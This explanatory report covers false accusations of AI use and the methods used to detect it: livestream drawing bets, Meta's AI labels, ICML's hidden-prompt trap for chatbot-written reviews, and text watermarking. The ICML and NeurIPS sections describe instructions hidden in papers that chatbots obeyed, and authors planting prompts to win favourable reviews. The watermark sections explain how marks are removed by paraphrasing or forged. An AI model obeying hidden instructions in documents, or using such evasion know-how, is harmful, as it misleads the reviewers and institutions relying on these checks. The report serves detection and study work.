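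### Drawing for a verdict

Some Chinese communities where people commission anime-style illustrations have invented the *AI duidu*, or livestreamed drawing bet, to settle these disputes. For *But Can You Draw It Live?*, Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who had been accusers, accused artists or intermediaries.

The accuser and the artist each deposit a stake with the intermediary, usually two or three times the price of the commission. The accuser often picks the subject, and the artist learns it only once the stream has started, so she has no time to generate a picture of it with AI. She draws for about two hours, sometimes with a second camera on her hands. Afterwards, viewers who can show that they are established artists or experienced buyers vote on whether she used AI for the disputed picture. In one case, 157 of 202 voters decided that the artist had used AI.

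The stake gives accusers something to lose, whereas they risk almost nothing by running someone's picture through a detector. In another case each side put up 800 yuan. With equal stakes, an accuser who cares only about money should bet if she thinks she has more than a 50% chance of winning. But she wins if the voters agree with her, whether or not the artist used AI.

When an accused artist accepts a bet to draw on a livestream, the result shows whether she can draw like that, not whether she used AI for the disputed picture. A skilled artist who used AI to save time will pass, and an honest one may fail because she is tired or nervous. One accused artist drew for four hours after a full day's work while viewers mocked her. Another thought she would win if she finished a drawing by hand, and learned only after losing that the rules were different. One accuser observed that artists sometimes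 avoided correcting lines on camera in case it looked suspicious. Refusing the bet is also risky, because people may treat a refusal as a confession.

Accusers win most of the bets. One interviewee guessed that only ten or twenty artists had ever cleared themselves, and another said that people rarely challenge artists whose work shows no obvious problems. We don't know how many of the artists who lost were innocent. Only three of the interviewees had been accused, and none of them won. Shen and colleagues found few ways for a wrongly accused artist to get her reputation back. One artist reported the online abuse to the police, who opened a case.

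Most of those interviewed still thought the bets were worth having, mainly as a deterrent. Public scrutiny may make it riskier to pass off AI pictures as drawings, but the study has no figures on whether fewer people do it.

### Meta's "Made with AI" label

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, started putting a "Made with AI" label on pictures in May 2024. Ganesh's *Meta Revises AI Image Labels After Photographer Feedback* reports that the company relied on C2PA and IPTC metadata. Photographers soon found the label on real photos they had only touched up. The former White House photographer Pete Souza got one on a film photo he had taken of a basketball game 40 years earlier. APH Networks' *Instagram’s ‘Made with AI’ label swapped out for ‘AI info’* reports that he suspected the cause was Adobe's cropping tool or flattening the image before saving it.

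In July 2024 Meta changed the wording of its label to "AI info", which users could click for an explanation. Meta says in *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, published by Partnership on AI, that it had found the label on pictures with minor AI edits. It kept using the same metadata to decide which pictures to label.

Most of these labels were probably not detector errors, because Meta was relying on a record that an AI tool had been used on the file, and that record may well have been correct. The mistake was calling a cropped photograph "made" with AI. The new wording is accurate for both a retouched portrait and a wholly invented scene, so viewers now have to click to find out which one they are looking at.

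In 2025, Pinterest began labelling pictures "AI modified" using classifiers as well as metadata, so the label can appear on a picture whose file contains no record of AI use. The company admits that these systems "aren't perfect" and lets users appeal, but 404 Media describes an artist, Zakuga, still fighting to have the label taken off.

YouTube started labelling videos automatically in May 2026, and its rules handle mistakes better. According to The Washington Times (2026), creators can remove a label they think is wrong unless they used YouTube's own AI tools or the file's metadata marks the video as fully AI-generated. Honest creators can therefore correct a wrong guess, but labels based on a record of AI use are harder to dispute. YouTube also says that disclosing AI use does not affect a video's earnings.

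In a separate case that spring, YouTube's algorithm flagged Marie Hart and Peter Heacock's stop-motion films as AI-generated, though the couple animate their tiny puppet grandmother by hand. Their channel could no longer earn money. Cartoon Brew reports that the films then went viral, with millions of likes and views. This may have left the couple better off, but few wrongly flagged artists can expect that.

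### What honest artists do to protect themselves

In these accounts, artists most often defend themselves by publishing evidence of how they made their work. Automaton's *Famous Japanese illustrator accused of using AI generated art* (2023) reports that fans accused the Japanese illustrator Rui Araizumi of selling AI art in 2023, after Araizumi posted pictures in an unfamiliar style, and that the artist replied with videos and screenshots of the layered files. The illustrator David Revoy answers the usual accusations on a permanent page, *Frequent A.I Questions*, with old work and monthly reports on new projects.

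Sketches and recordings of the drawing process are becoming less convincing as evidence. The Chinese artists in Shen and colleagues' study used to post such recordings, until people decided that AI could fake those too. One accuser treated a video as further proof of guilt because it started at the line work, without a rough draft. TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art* calls that practice "human washing" in its headline. An artist who copies an AI picture by hand would have genuine sketches and a genuine time-lapse of a design that AI generated.

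Photographers can keep the raw file from the camera to help show that a picture is real. World Press Photo, a leading photojournalism contest, asks for it along with the frames taken just before and after. This evidence works for planned shoots, but people often don't have raw files for phone snaps or old pictures.

Some artists may also become more cautious about style. Shen and colleagues argue that artists feel pressure to keep drawing the same way because a sudden change attracts suspicion, as it did for Araizumi. Revoy, however, says he will keep using the yellow tones he has used for years, even though people now associate them with AI pictures.

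Avoiding AI editing tools probably does more to reduce the risk. When NewsGuard had chatbots improve the lighting and blur the backgrounds of its 15 real photos, the five detectors flagged between 27% and 93% of them. Photographers who give up such tools lose some convenience, but they don't harm labelling.

Glaze, a tool that subtly alters pictures to stop AI models from copying an artist's style, can also make AI detection less accurate. In Ha and colleagues' tests, it raised the detector Hive's false-positive rate on human art from 0% to 3% and the share of AI pictures Hive missed from 3% to 32%. As more honest artists use Glaze, detector makers have less reason to treat traces of it as suspicious, which also helps people who apply it to AI pictures.

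Stripping metadata does the most damage to honest labelling. A photographer who cropped a real picture with an AI-assisted tool could avoid Meta's label by uploading a copy without the metadata, such as a screenshot. She would not be misleading anyone about what she photographed, but people posting AI fakes can avoid the label the same way.

Suppose a platform that relies only on metadata receives 1,000 pictures: 100 fully AI-generated, 100 real but retouched with AI, and 800 untouched. If all the metadata survives, the platform labels 200 pictures, half of them AI-generated, and every unlabelled picture is real. If 80 of the people posting AI pictures and 50 of the retouchers strip the metadata, the platform labels 70 pictures, only 20 of them AI-generated, and 80 AI pictures go unlabelled. The retouchers contribute to this indirectly, because if half of them strip their files, missing metadata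 looks normal and the platform can't treat it as a warning sign.

Stripping the C2PA record from a picture can also hurt the photographer, because the record could have shown that a camera took it. PhotoWorkout advises photographers to switch the record on for that reason. Photographers have to weigh the risk of an embarrassing label now against the risk of having no proof later, and a platform that labels light edits as "Made with AI" gives them a reason to strip the record.

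Nobody seems to have measured how common these habits are. Shen and colleagues recruited people already involved in disputes, and the other accounts mostly describe one artist each. Meta could answer part of the question from its own records by comparing the share of uploaded photos that carried editing metadata before the "Made with AI" label appeared in May 2024, while it was in use, and after it changed to "AI info" in July. If photographers were stripping metadata to avoid the label, that share should have fallen in May and perhaps recovered after July.

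## What happened when a conference used a method that almost never accuses wrongly?

The accusations against students, novelists and artists rested mostly on how their work looked. In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) instead hid text in each paper it sent out for review, instructing any chatbot given the paper to include two particular phrases in its review. ICML then searched the reviews for those phrases and rejected 497 papers because the reviewers nominated by their authors had broken a promise not to use AI. The organisers estimated the chance of even one coincidental match at about one in 10,000.

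In computer science, a paper at a leading conference can count for as much as a journal article. ICML, a large AI conference, received 24,661 submissions in 2026, nearly four times as many as in 2023. To find enough reviewers, it required authors to nominate one of themselves for each submission as a "reciprocal reviewer" to judge other people's papers. Overloaded reviewers have an obvious reason to let a chatbot do the job, and many had been doing so. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, cites an estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews at ICLR 2024, another large AI conference, were AI-assisted.

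### Two rules for reviewers

ICML had banned chatbots from reviewing in 2025. For 2026 it offered two policies. Policy A banned them at every stage, apart from incidental use in tools such as spell checkers. Policy B let reviewers use a chatbot to understand a paper and polish their own review, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

*Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) explains why the organisers offered two policies. In a small survey of past reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred the looser rule. Authors could insist that only Policy A reviewers see their paper, but if they did, any of them who also reviewed had to accept Policy A. The organisers hoped that people who had opted in would be more likely to comply.

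Everyone ICML later punished had said they preferred Policy A or would accept either policy. They could also have known the penalty, since ICML warned in the policy that it might reject the submissions of reviewers who violated it.

### What ICML found

The organisers drew two phrases at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 795 reviews by 506 Policy A reviewers contained both phrases drawn for the paper under review. Someone checked each of these reviews by hand, in case the reviewer had only noticed the hidden text and commented on it.

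ICML deleted the 795 reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool, along with all their reviews, because more than half of those reviews matched. It rejected every paper whose nominated reviewer had been flagged, about 2% of all submissions.

The organisers first announced that the 497 papers belonged to 506 reciprocal reviewers. On 26 March they corrected the number of reviewers to 398, because the other 108 flagged reviewers were not reciprocal reviewers of active submissions. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected figures, though several of the organisers co-wrote it.

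### Why a coincidence is so unlikely

A dictionary of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.4 billion possible pairs. If a human reviewer happens to use 20 of the phrases, those form 190 pairs, so the chance that the paper's own pair is among them is 190 in 14.4 billion, or about one in 76 million. If all of the roughly 53,000 Policy A reviews used 20 phrases, the chance of even one false match would be about one in 1,400. The organisers' figure of one in 10,000 is what we would expect if each review contained about eight of the phrases.

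Using two phrases greatly reduces false flags. With only one, the same reviewer would have a 20 in 170,000 chance of matching, and 53,000 such reviews would produce about six false flags.

The method comes from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. One of them, Nihar Shah, was ICML's scientific integrity chair. Their proof treats the human review as fixed and the organisers' draw as the only random thing. If a review happens to contain k of the W possible watermarks, the chance that the organisers drew one of those k is k/W. For a whole conference, the chance of even one false flag is at most

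(accidental occurrences in all the reviews, added together) / W.

One of the watermarks Rao and colleagues used was an invented citation, a surname and a year, chosen at random from 109,989 possibilities. They searched 10,022 reviews from 2021, before ChatGPT, and found that about 320 of the possible citations appeared in them by chance. The chance of any false flag in the whole set was therefore at most 320/109,989, or 0.3%. A standard statistical correction would have given each review an equal share of the permitted error, which would have been too strict to flag anything. Rao and colleagues instead set one limit on the chance of a false flag across the whole collection. If accidental matches exceed that limit, they discard the reviews or watermarks with the most matches before looking at which watermarks the organisers drew.

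Rao and colleagues then mixed 100 AI-written reviews carrying the citations into the 10,022 human ones. When they allowed at most a 1% chance of even one false flag, the test caught all 100 and flagged no human review. When they lowered the limit to 0.1%, it caught 92 and again flagged no human review.

The proof assumes nothing about how people write, so a plain or formulaic writer runs practically no more risk of being wrongly accused than anyone else. Garland's limit doesn't apply, because it concerns tools that have only the text, and ICML also had a secret it had chosen itself.

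The guarantee depends on the choice of phrases. Rao and colleagues also tried drawing from 1,000 rare technical terms. The average human review contained more than four of them, and the randomly chosen term appeared by chance in 0.4% of human reviews. At that rate, 53,000 reviews would produce about 200 false flags if a conference punished every match.

### What a match leaves open

A match is very strong evidence that some of the review came from a chatbot that had read the PDF, but it doesn't show how much. The reviewer may have pasted in a complete AI review, or written her own and had a chatbot that had the paper rework it. Agarwal and colleagues say they make no judgement about a flagged review's quality or its author's intentions.

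This didn't matter under Policy A, because both reviewers had broken the rule. Under Policy B, the second reviewer might have been doing what the policy allowed, so a match could not prove a violation, and ICML took no action on those matches.

The method also works only when the person checking supplies a document that the chatbot has to read. A conference can mark the papers it sends to reviewers, but not the papers that authors write, so NeurIPS used an ordinary detector for its track of opinion papers. According to Wang and colleagues, the detector gave 28.2% of 969 submissions its maximum AI score when it scanned them whole, but a check in 100-word windows put the high-confidence share at 12.7%. The marking method has no setting like window size that could change its result, because it checks whether a review contains two specific phrases.

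### How much it missed

The test found only a small part of the AI use. Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,486 people who had worked on the conference, excluding those ICML had caught, and ran the detector Pangram on samples of reviews.

| | Policy A (no AI) | Policy B (limited AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing both hidden phrases | 1.5% of about 53,000 | 2.9% of about 34,000 |
| Surveyed reviewers who said they had used a chatbot | 22.5% | 91.5% |
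| Reviews Pangram classed as human, from reviewers assigned a policy at random | 48.2% | 35.4% |

More than nine in ten Policy B reviewers said they had used a chatbot, and they were allowed to give it the paper, yet only 2.9% of their reviews contained the phrases. Chatbots ignoring the hidden instruction don't explain a gap that large, because most leading models followed it more than 80% of the time in the organisers' own trials. The reviewers' answers suggest a better explanation. Most used a chatbot to polish their own sentences or to understand the paper, and neither use necessarily puts the phrases in the review. The test mainly catches people who copy text that a chatbot wrote after being given the PDF.

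Pangram's figures warrant more caution. Policy A allowed grammar checkers, which may have altered some of the reviews that Pangram did not class as human. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha et al., 2026) found that detectors mistake reviews written jointly by a person and an AI for fully AI-generated ones, and that none was accurate enough to identify AI use in peer review. If ICML had punished everyone whose review Pangram did not class as human, it would have acted on roughly half of the Policy A reviews, about 25,000, without knowing which reviewers had cheated.

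### Did it deter anyone?

For an honest reviewer, the test is close to the ideal case in the deterrence model. Her risk of a false flag, f, is almost zero, so she has no reason to make her prose rougher, save drafts or pay for a humanizer.

The chance of catching a rule-breaker, p, was low. ICML assigned about 11,000 reviewers to Policy A and caught 506, or 4.6%. If 22.5% of the rest also used a chatbot, as the survey suggests, the test caught fewer than one in five rule-breakers. The share is lower still if some respondents didn't admit it. With p at 0.18, f at zero and the penalty S at 100, the deterrence limit is 18, compared with 75 for the imaginary detector that flags 80% of AI work and 5% of honest work. A low rate of false accusations doesn't deter people by itself, though ICML's real penalty may have been severe enough to make up some of the difference. Losing a paper can mean losing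 months of work, but the 108 flagged reviewers who weren't reciprocal reviewers lost only their reviews or their place in the pool.

The best evidence that ICML changed behaviour comes from an experiment in which it randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to Policy A, the ban on AI, and 912 to Policy B. All of them had said they would accept either policy. Pangram classified 500 reviews from each group, and the share it labelled human was 13 percentage points higher under the ban, although about half the Policy A reviews still showed signs of AI. Veselovsky and colleagues got a smaller difference when they forbade online workers to use AI and threatened to monitor them.

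We can't attribute this difference to the hidden phrases, because Policy A reviewers faced both a rule and a threat, while Policy B reviewers faced neither for ordinary chatbot use. Many seem to have cared about the rule itself, since 62% of the 609 reviewers who explained why they hadn't used a chatbot mentioned the policy. But they may have meant that they keep their word, or that they were afraid of losing a paper.

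The method was public for almost the whole review period, and Agarwal and colleagues concede that it isn't hard to get round. Matches still turned up in about 1% of all reviews. We can't judge from the number caught whether the threat worked, because the 795 would not include any reviewers who heard about the hidden text and either stopped using chatbots or found a way to avoid the phrases. The people caught were probably those who hadn't heard about it or hadn't taken it seriously.

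Publicity could also change what happens next time. In Dench and Joyce's trial, students ignored a general warning about copying but changed their behaviour once instructors had caught them. After ICML's 497 rejections, a whole research field knows that a conference is willing to act, which may deter people who ignored the rules before, but the field also knows how the test works.

### Who paid for it

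The organisers almost certainly accused the right people, but the penalty also fell on people they hadn't accused. A rejected paper belongs to all its authors, and most of the co-authors had presumably broken no rule. Their position resembles that of the person in Lando's misread number plate example, except that co-authors have some control. They help choose which author to nominate as a reviewer, so they have a reason to ask the nominee about chatbots. Other authors suffered too, because area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of each paper, had to replace deleted reviews, and the organisers warned that reviewers whose own papers had been rejected might stop responding.

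It is less clear whether AI use made the reviews worse. The ICLR 2024 study that Wang and colleagues cite linked an AI-assisted review to a 3.1-point higher chance of acceptance. At ICML, Kim and colleagues randomly switched 10% of the papers that allowed Policy B to Policy A. ICML accepted 27.0% of the switched papers and 26.5% of the others, and average scores were nearly identical. Reviews under Policy B were about 7% longer. Many reviewers broke the policies, so this comparison could easily miss an effect of having a chatbot write a whole review. It also doesn't settle the ethical question, because authors had asked for reviewers who would not use chatbots on 7,041 papers, and ICML had promised them that.

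Shah told The Transmitter (*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026) that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for the method because they were tired of reviewers pasting in AI text. Some of Kim and colleagues' respondents also praised it, but several called it "already obsolete", since reviewers and newer models could get round it. Others thought that rules nobody can enforce "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". That criticism fits a ban that people can break unnoticed, though it is hard to say that these flags punished honest reviewers.

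### NeurIPS tries it too

NeurIPS also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026, after Shah shared ICML's method with the NeurIPS team. Its rules let reviewers use chatbots for background research but not upload the papers, which are confidential. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objected that the trap "presumes bad faith" in a system built on trust.

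Auer also came close to making a false accusation himself. He found a hidden prompt in the first paper he was reviewing, assumed its authors had planted it, and initially rejected the paper. His suspicion was reasonable, because authors have hidden requests for favourable reviews in their own manuscripts. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 audit that found 18 such papers. Auer withdrew his objection after finding a prompt in a second paper and reading other reviewers' posts. NeurIPS says it has told reviewers who noticed the prompts not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer who never asks could still wrongly blame the authors, even though the method protects reviewers from false accusations.

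We also can't assume that NeurIPS's test is as safe as ICML's. The Transmitter lists "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper" among the test's telltale phrases, and a human reviewer could easily write either. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. Rao and colleagues' guarantee would be far weaker if NeurIPS reused a few common phrases, though the test could still be sound if it combined many phrases at random. The organisers won't discuss the details because they say that would make the prompts less effective, and they don't appear to have published how many reviewers they caught.

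Wang and colleagues found few studies that track both how people respond to a conference's new safeguard and what the organisers do next. How reviewers adapt over several years is still an open question.

NeurIPS is also testing a way to observe some AI use directly. In its 2026 reviewing experiment, volunteer reviewers will review some papers unaided and others with a chatbot built into the reviewing site, which records their full conversations. The records will show how those reviewers used that chatbot, but not whether they also used another one outside the site.

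## Would watermarks end false accusations?

ICML could hide phrases in the papers it sent to reviewers because it controlled those files. Students and novelists don't work from marked files, so the company that runs the chatbot has to build a watermark into the text it produces. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all now do this for at least some of their output. A watermark can make false accusations very rare for people who use no AI, if whoever checks their work relies on the watermark test alone. The test can't clear someone whom an ordinary detector has already flagged, and it can cause trouble for people who used AI within the rules.

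### Counting green words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the easiest design to follow. The watermark works on tokens, which are words or parts of words, but is easier to explain with whole words.

1. Before the model picks each word, a program combines a secret key with the previous word and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half. The same key and previous word always give the same split.
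2. The program adds a small bonus to the score of every green word, and the model then chooses as usual. Where several words would do, it usually ends up with a green one. Where only one will do, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the bonus makes little difference.
3. Anyone with the key can later redo the split at each word of a finished text and count the green words, without needing the model.

Someone who writes without the key should land on a green word about half the time. The test measures how far the count exceeds that:

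z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of words, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. Suppose γ is one half and 140 of 200 words are green. Chance would give 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1, so z is 40/7.1, or about 5.7. Unmarked text would score that high about once in 130 million tries. The same proportion of green words is much weaker evidence in a shorter text:

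| Words | Green words | z | Chance of scoring this high without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 2.8 | 1 in 430 |
| 100 | 70 | 4.0 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 200 | 140 | 5.7 | 1 in 130 million |

Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text as watermarked when its z-score is above 4. They had a small model write about 500 watermarked passages of 200 tokens each, and the test flagged 98.4% of them.

The calculation doesn't depend on human prose being varied or surprising. A student with a small English vocabulary lands on green words half the time like anyone else, so she has no reason to swap "devoid" for "without" or to avoid em dashes. The main exception is repetition. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", using the name thirty times in an honest essay adds thirty green words. The test can avoid this by counting each repeated pair once.

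### Who marks text now

According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Google introduced its SynthID watermark for images in August 2023 and extended it to text and video in May 2024. By May 2026 it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, and OpenAI was among the companies that had adopted it. The text version uses a kind of tournament between candidate words rather than a green list. The key and the preceding few words influence which candidate wins.

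Anthropic uses a version of the same method. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A random number would normally decide between them, but with the watermark, the key and the preceding words decide. The watermark is on by default everywhere, and users can't switch it off. Anthropic began with models launched from 2 August 2026, when the EU's marking rules took effect, and has since added older ones.

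OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. Sharma (2026) reports in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* that ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex would carry it in the EU first. Developers elsewhere who use OpenAI's models can choose to turn it on. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology "with significant limitations".

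Few people can test text for a watermark. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a detector that anyone can use, but it covers images, video and audio, not text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview for text, open to eligible organisations, including educational ones. OpenAI is giving access first to approved researchers and specialist organisations. A university can therefore apply to check essays for Claude's mark, but an ordinary teacher can't check them for ChatGPT's.

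### False flags that remain

A watermark test can have a higher error rate than advertised. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the key. The usual guarantee covers the average over all the keys a company might have drawn, but the company draws one and uses it for everything. If 90% of keys never flag human text and the other 10% flag a tenth of it, the average is 1%, but a company with one of the bad keys wrongly flags 10% of human text. ICML avoided this by drawing new phrases for every paper, so an unlucky draw could affect only the reviews of that paper.

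Dao and colleagues tried 1,000 random keys on collections of 10,000 unwatermarked texts, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1%. With up to 15% of keys, the green-list method wrongly flagged more than 1.5% of a collection. With their reconstruction of textGrain, this happened with at most 4.5% of keys. A key that flags too many texts tends to count common word pairs as green, so human writing in general looks slightly watermarked.

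SynthID's main text detector has a different problem. No formula gives the score that unwatermarked text would get by chance, so its makers have to set the threshold by running the detector on human text. When Dao and colleagues set it using ordinary web pages, the detector worked as intended on other pages from the same source, but on Python code the average key flagged more than a third of the human-written samples. On about half of their text collections, nearly every key stayed within the limit on false positives, and on the rest nearly every key exceeded it. Google and Anthropic haven't published the details of the detectors they use, so outsiders can't tell whether those make the same mistakes.

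Student essays differ from Python code and may fall in the half on which the test works as expected. A university could check by running the test on essays that students wrote before ChatGPT, as Reagle did with Pangram. If the test flagged none of 3,000 old essays as watermarked, its true false positive rate would very probably be below 0.1%.

For watermarks with a known chance level, Dao and colleagues recommend a much stricter cut-off. To keep the false-positive rate to 1%, the test should flag a text only if its score would occur by chance less than once in 40,000 tries, which is close to Kirchenbauer's z of 4. With this cut-off, no key exceeded the 1% limit. The reconstructed textGrain still caught 99.9% of marked 1,000-token passages, though stricter cut-offs reduce detection more on short texts.

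The cut-off matters as much for a watermark as for any detector. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that textGrain's test detects the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages at a 1% false-positive target. That target is about 240 times the false-positive rate Pangram claims for its detector. A school that switched from Pangram to a watermark test at that setting could falsely accuse more students.

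An accused writer also can't check a watermark result, because only someone with the key can test for the mark. At Adelphi, Orion Newby's parents could at least run his essay through two other detectors. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to find out from outside whether Claude's text carries a mark. Ten attempts with a published method found nothing in a model that Anthropic says it marks. A redesigned test did find a pattern, which two sibling models lacked. But the marked model had refused 44% of the requests, unevenly across the conditions, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. Anthropic later marked the siblings too, and one of them then showed a similar pattern, which makes a real watermark the likelier explanation. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) makes the broader point that outsiders can't confirm what either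 Google or Anthropic says about its mark.

### Why a missing mark doesn't clear anyone

If a test finds no watermark, a person may have written the text, a model without a watermark may have written it, or the text may be too short or too heavily edited for the mark to be detected. Editing weakens a mark quickly. SynthID and textGrain both test each token together with the four before it, so changing one token can spoil the evidence at that position and the next four. If someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random, only about 24% of positions (0.75⁵) keep both their original token and the four before it.

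OpenAI's results show a similar decline. Lazovsky (2026), writing for the Russian site Lifehacker, reports that on 400-token passages the test detected about 92% of watermarked texts before editing, 66% after a tenth of the words were replaced with synonyms, and 17% after a quarter were. In the deterrence model, with a penalty of 100 and a 1% false-positive rate, replacing a quarter of the words lowers the largest gain that the threat can outweigh from 91 to 16.

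Automatic paraphrasing does similar damage. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *The Feasibility of Topic-Based Watermarking on Academic Peer Reviews*, had a language model write reviews of about 200 tokens. SynthID's test detected 91% of the marked reviews, but only 14% or 17% after paraphrasing, depending on the tool. A method that ties the green list to the subject of the paper under review held up better, at 85% and 88%, though it did much worse when the researchers gave the model example reviews to imitate. Nemecek and colleagues add that people can switch to a chatbot without a watermark. The test doesn't deter someone who does that, because her risk of a match is the same whether she cheats or not.

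This limits how much a watermark can help someone whom a detector has flagged. In the earlier example, a detector with a 10% false-positive rate flagged 240 AI users and 70 honest students. Suppose 60% of the AI users used a chatbot that watermarks its text, and the watermark test catches 80% of their essays. The test flags 115 of the 240 AI users and, at a 1% false-positive rate, about one honest student. Of the 194 students it doesn't flag, about 36% are honest, up from 23% before the test. If the AI users had edited their essays enough to cut the catch rate to 17%, only 24% of the students it doesn't flag would be honest. A panel would be wrong to treat a clean result as proof of innocence, and an honest student would gain little from asking for the test.

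A school that acts on a positive result from either a detector or a watermark test keeps all the detector's false positives. Watermarks reduce false accusations only if the school stops acting on detector scores, and then it will miss people who use models without watermarks.

Kundizeza's prizewinning story also predates Anthropic's and OpenAI's text watermarks by more than a year, so testing for them today would not help the Caine Prize determine whether either company's chatbot wrote it.

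### What a genuine mark leaves open

A watermark shows that a particular company's AI probably produced some of the words, but not who used the AI, why, or whether a rule forbade it. The text of *Shy Girl* would have carried the same watermark whether the novelist or her editor had used the AI. Watermarks also survive copying, so a student who quotes at length from a press release that Claude wrote could hand in watermarked text without using a chatbot.

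How strongly a watermark registers depends largely on the kind of help Claude gave. Anthropic says that when someone asks Claude to correct only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words remain the writer's, and the few corrections may be too sparse to detect. In a translation, Claude chooses every word, so the mark is as strong as in an essay it wrote from scratch. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports the company's warning that even proofreading or formatting may trigger a match. CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, notes that EU law doesn't require marks on standard assistive editing but doesn't forbid them.

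Suppose a course allows translation tools. One student writes her essay in Mandarin and has Claude translate it, and another has Claude write the whole essay. Both essays match the watermark, and the test can't distinguish them. The school could take no action on such matches, as ICML did under its looser policy, or ask for the Mandarin draft, which would be strong evidence of how she wrote the essay. If it treats every match as an offence, the burden will fall mainly on second-language writers, even though the test result doesn't depend on their English.

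Someone could also forge a watermark. A person who learned enough about which word choices a key makes more likely could produce text that tests as watermarked even though the chatbot didn't write it. Researchers call the learning step watermark stealing. A student who uploads her own file to the university is fairly safe from this, because a forger would have to alter that file. The danger is greater for texts that circulate without a clear source, such as a leaked letter or a manuscript passed on by someone else. The possibility of forgery also lets a writer who did use a chatbot claim that someone planted the mark.

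Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that a company can publish its watermark detection method, including the key, or keep it private and check text on request. Publishing the key would let an accused writer check the result herself, but would also make watermarks easier to forge and remove. Keeping it secret makes forgery harder, but the writer then has to trust the company's result.

### How users react to being marked

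The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had developed a text watermark but not released it. In an April 2023 survey of ChatGPT users, nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it carried a watermark and a rival didn't, and 69% expected cheating detection to lead to false accusations. OpenAI worried that a watermark could stigmatise AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers, a concern that BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* also discusses.

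The survey asked people what they would do if only ChatGPT had a watermark. That situation has changed, since about 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, had signed the EU's code of practice on marking by August 2026. But people can still run downloadable models on their own computers, where nobody can make them keep a watermark switched on. Anthropic began marking its text worldwide before OpenAI, which put it close to the situation in the survey. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* describes Claude users cancelling, and fearing that others would misread a mark. It gives no count, so we can't compare their number with OpenAI's 30%.

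Honest users may also switch to unmarked tools. A scientist who has Claude translate her papers with her journal's permission may do so to avoid explaining a watermark match to every editor. As people like her leave, a larger share of the marked text comes from people who broke a rule or didn't know about the mark, so editors have more reason to treat a match as suspicious. Photographers who strip metadata from lightly retouched pictures have a similar effect on image labels.

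Unlike a detector, a watermark gives people who write without AI a reason to keep doing so. In Liang and colleagues' tests, having a chatbot enrich an honest essay's vocabulary made false flags rarer, but a chatbot that watermarks its output would add a watermark to an essay that had none. If a student's university checks only for watermarks, she is safest writing the essay herself. That advantage disappears if she doesn't know which test her teacher uses, because a humanizer may still look like protection against a detector.

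### The cost of admitting AI use

Honest labelling could settle many of these cases. If the student with the Mandarin draft says in advance that Claude translated it, a match confirms her account. But admitting AI use can reduce trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments in which people judged professors, analysts, designers and others who did or didn't disclose using AI. Those who disclosed it were trusted less in every experiment. The effect appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and under different wordings. It was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology.

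Schilke and Reimann also found that people lose more trust when somebody else exposes their AI use than when they disclose it themselves. So whether a writer is better off disclosing depends on her chance of exposure. Suppose she would lose 20 units of trust by admitting AI use and 30 by being exposed. She is better off admitting it only if her chance of exposure is above two-thirds. If her text is unedited and a test would catch it 92% of the time, she loses less by disclosing. If she has changed a quarter of the words and the chance is 17%, she loses less by keeping quiet, as she does if she uses a chatbot that doesn't watermark its text.

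A watermark encourages honesty mainly among people who hand in chatbot text nearly unchanged. Those who revise carefully have less reason to disclose, though many teachers would think better of how they used AI. A school can give them more reason by reducing the penalty for admitting it. Suppose it accepted without comment that a student had used AI to translate, and the harm to her from disclosing fell from 20 to 5. She would then be better off disclosing whenever her chance of exposure was above one in six.

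## What do watermarking laws require, and what does the behavioural evidence suggest they should add?

The EU, California and China now all require AI companies to mark at least some of what their systems produce. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly to help the public recognise deepfakes and scams. The rules therefore cover how companies mark content, and hardly touch what a school, publisher or employer may do to someone whose work carries a mark. In early December 2026 they compare as follows:

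| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark | Providers of generative AI systems | Anyone who makes a generative AI system open to the public in the state | AI service providers; users must also declare AI content they post |
| What they must mark | Text, images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes |
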